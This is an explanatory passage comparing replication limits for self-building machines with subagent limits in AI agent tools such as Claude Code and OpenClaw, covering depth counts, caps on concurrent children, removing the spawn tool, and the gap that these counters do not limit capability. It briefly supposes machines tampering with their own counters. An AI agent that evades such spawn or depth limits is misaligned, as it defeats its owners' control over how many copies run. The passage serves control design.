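A depth limit is easy to apply wherever the machines are, because each one can carry its own generation count, but it is harder to limit the number running at once. Claude Code can do so because a single program starts all the subagents in a session and tracks how many are running. Machines spread across the Moon would need a shared register, and a machine that lost contact with it would have to stop building or risk exceeding the limit. OpenClaw's limit of five children per parent needs no register, since each parent can count its own children. Combined with a depth limit, it caps the total number active at once, as long as every active machine stays in its parent's count.

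The ability to build is also unusually easy to remove in software. Claude Code removes one tool from a subagent's list, and the subagent can still do the rest of its job. A robot arm uses the same gripper and motors to assemble a pump or another arm, so its designer would have to withhold the plans or a special part instead.

None of these counters measures what a product can do. A packet with one hop left contains the same message it started with. A nested subagent in Claude Code runs by default on the same language model as the agent that started it, but users can assign it a more capable one. A subagent in the last layer may therefore write better software than any agent above it, even though it cannot start another subagent.

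This is partly an advantage for a designer, because the count can fall by exactly one at each generation without anyone measuring complexity, and the machines need not get worse at their work. But an owner who wants later machines to be less dangerous, or less able to tamper with their counters, needs a separate limit on what those machines can do.
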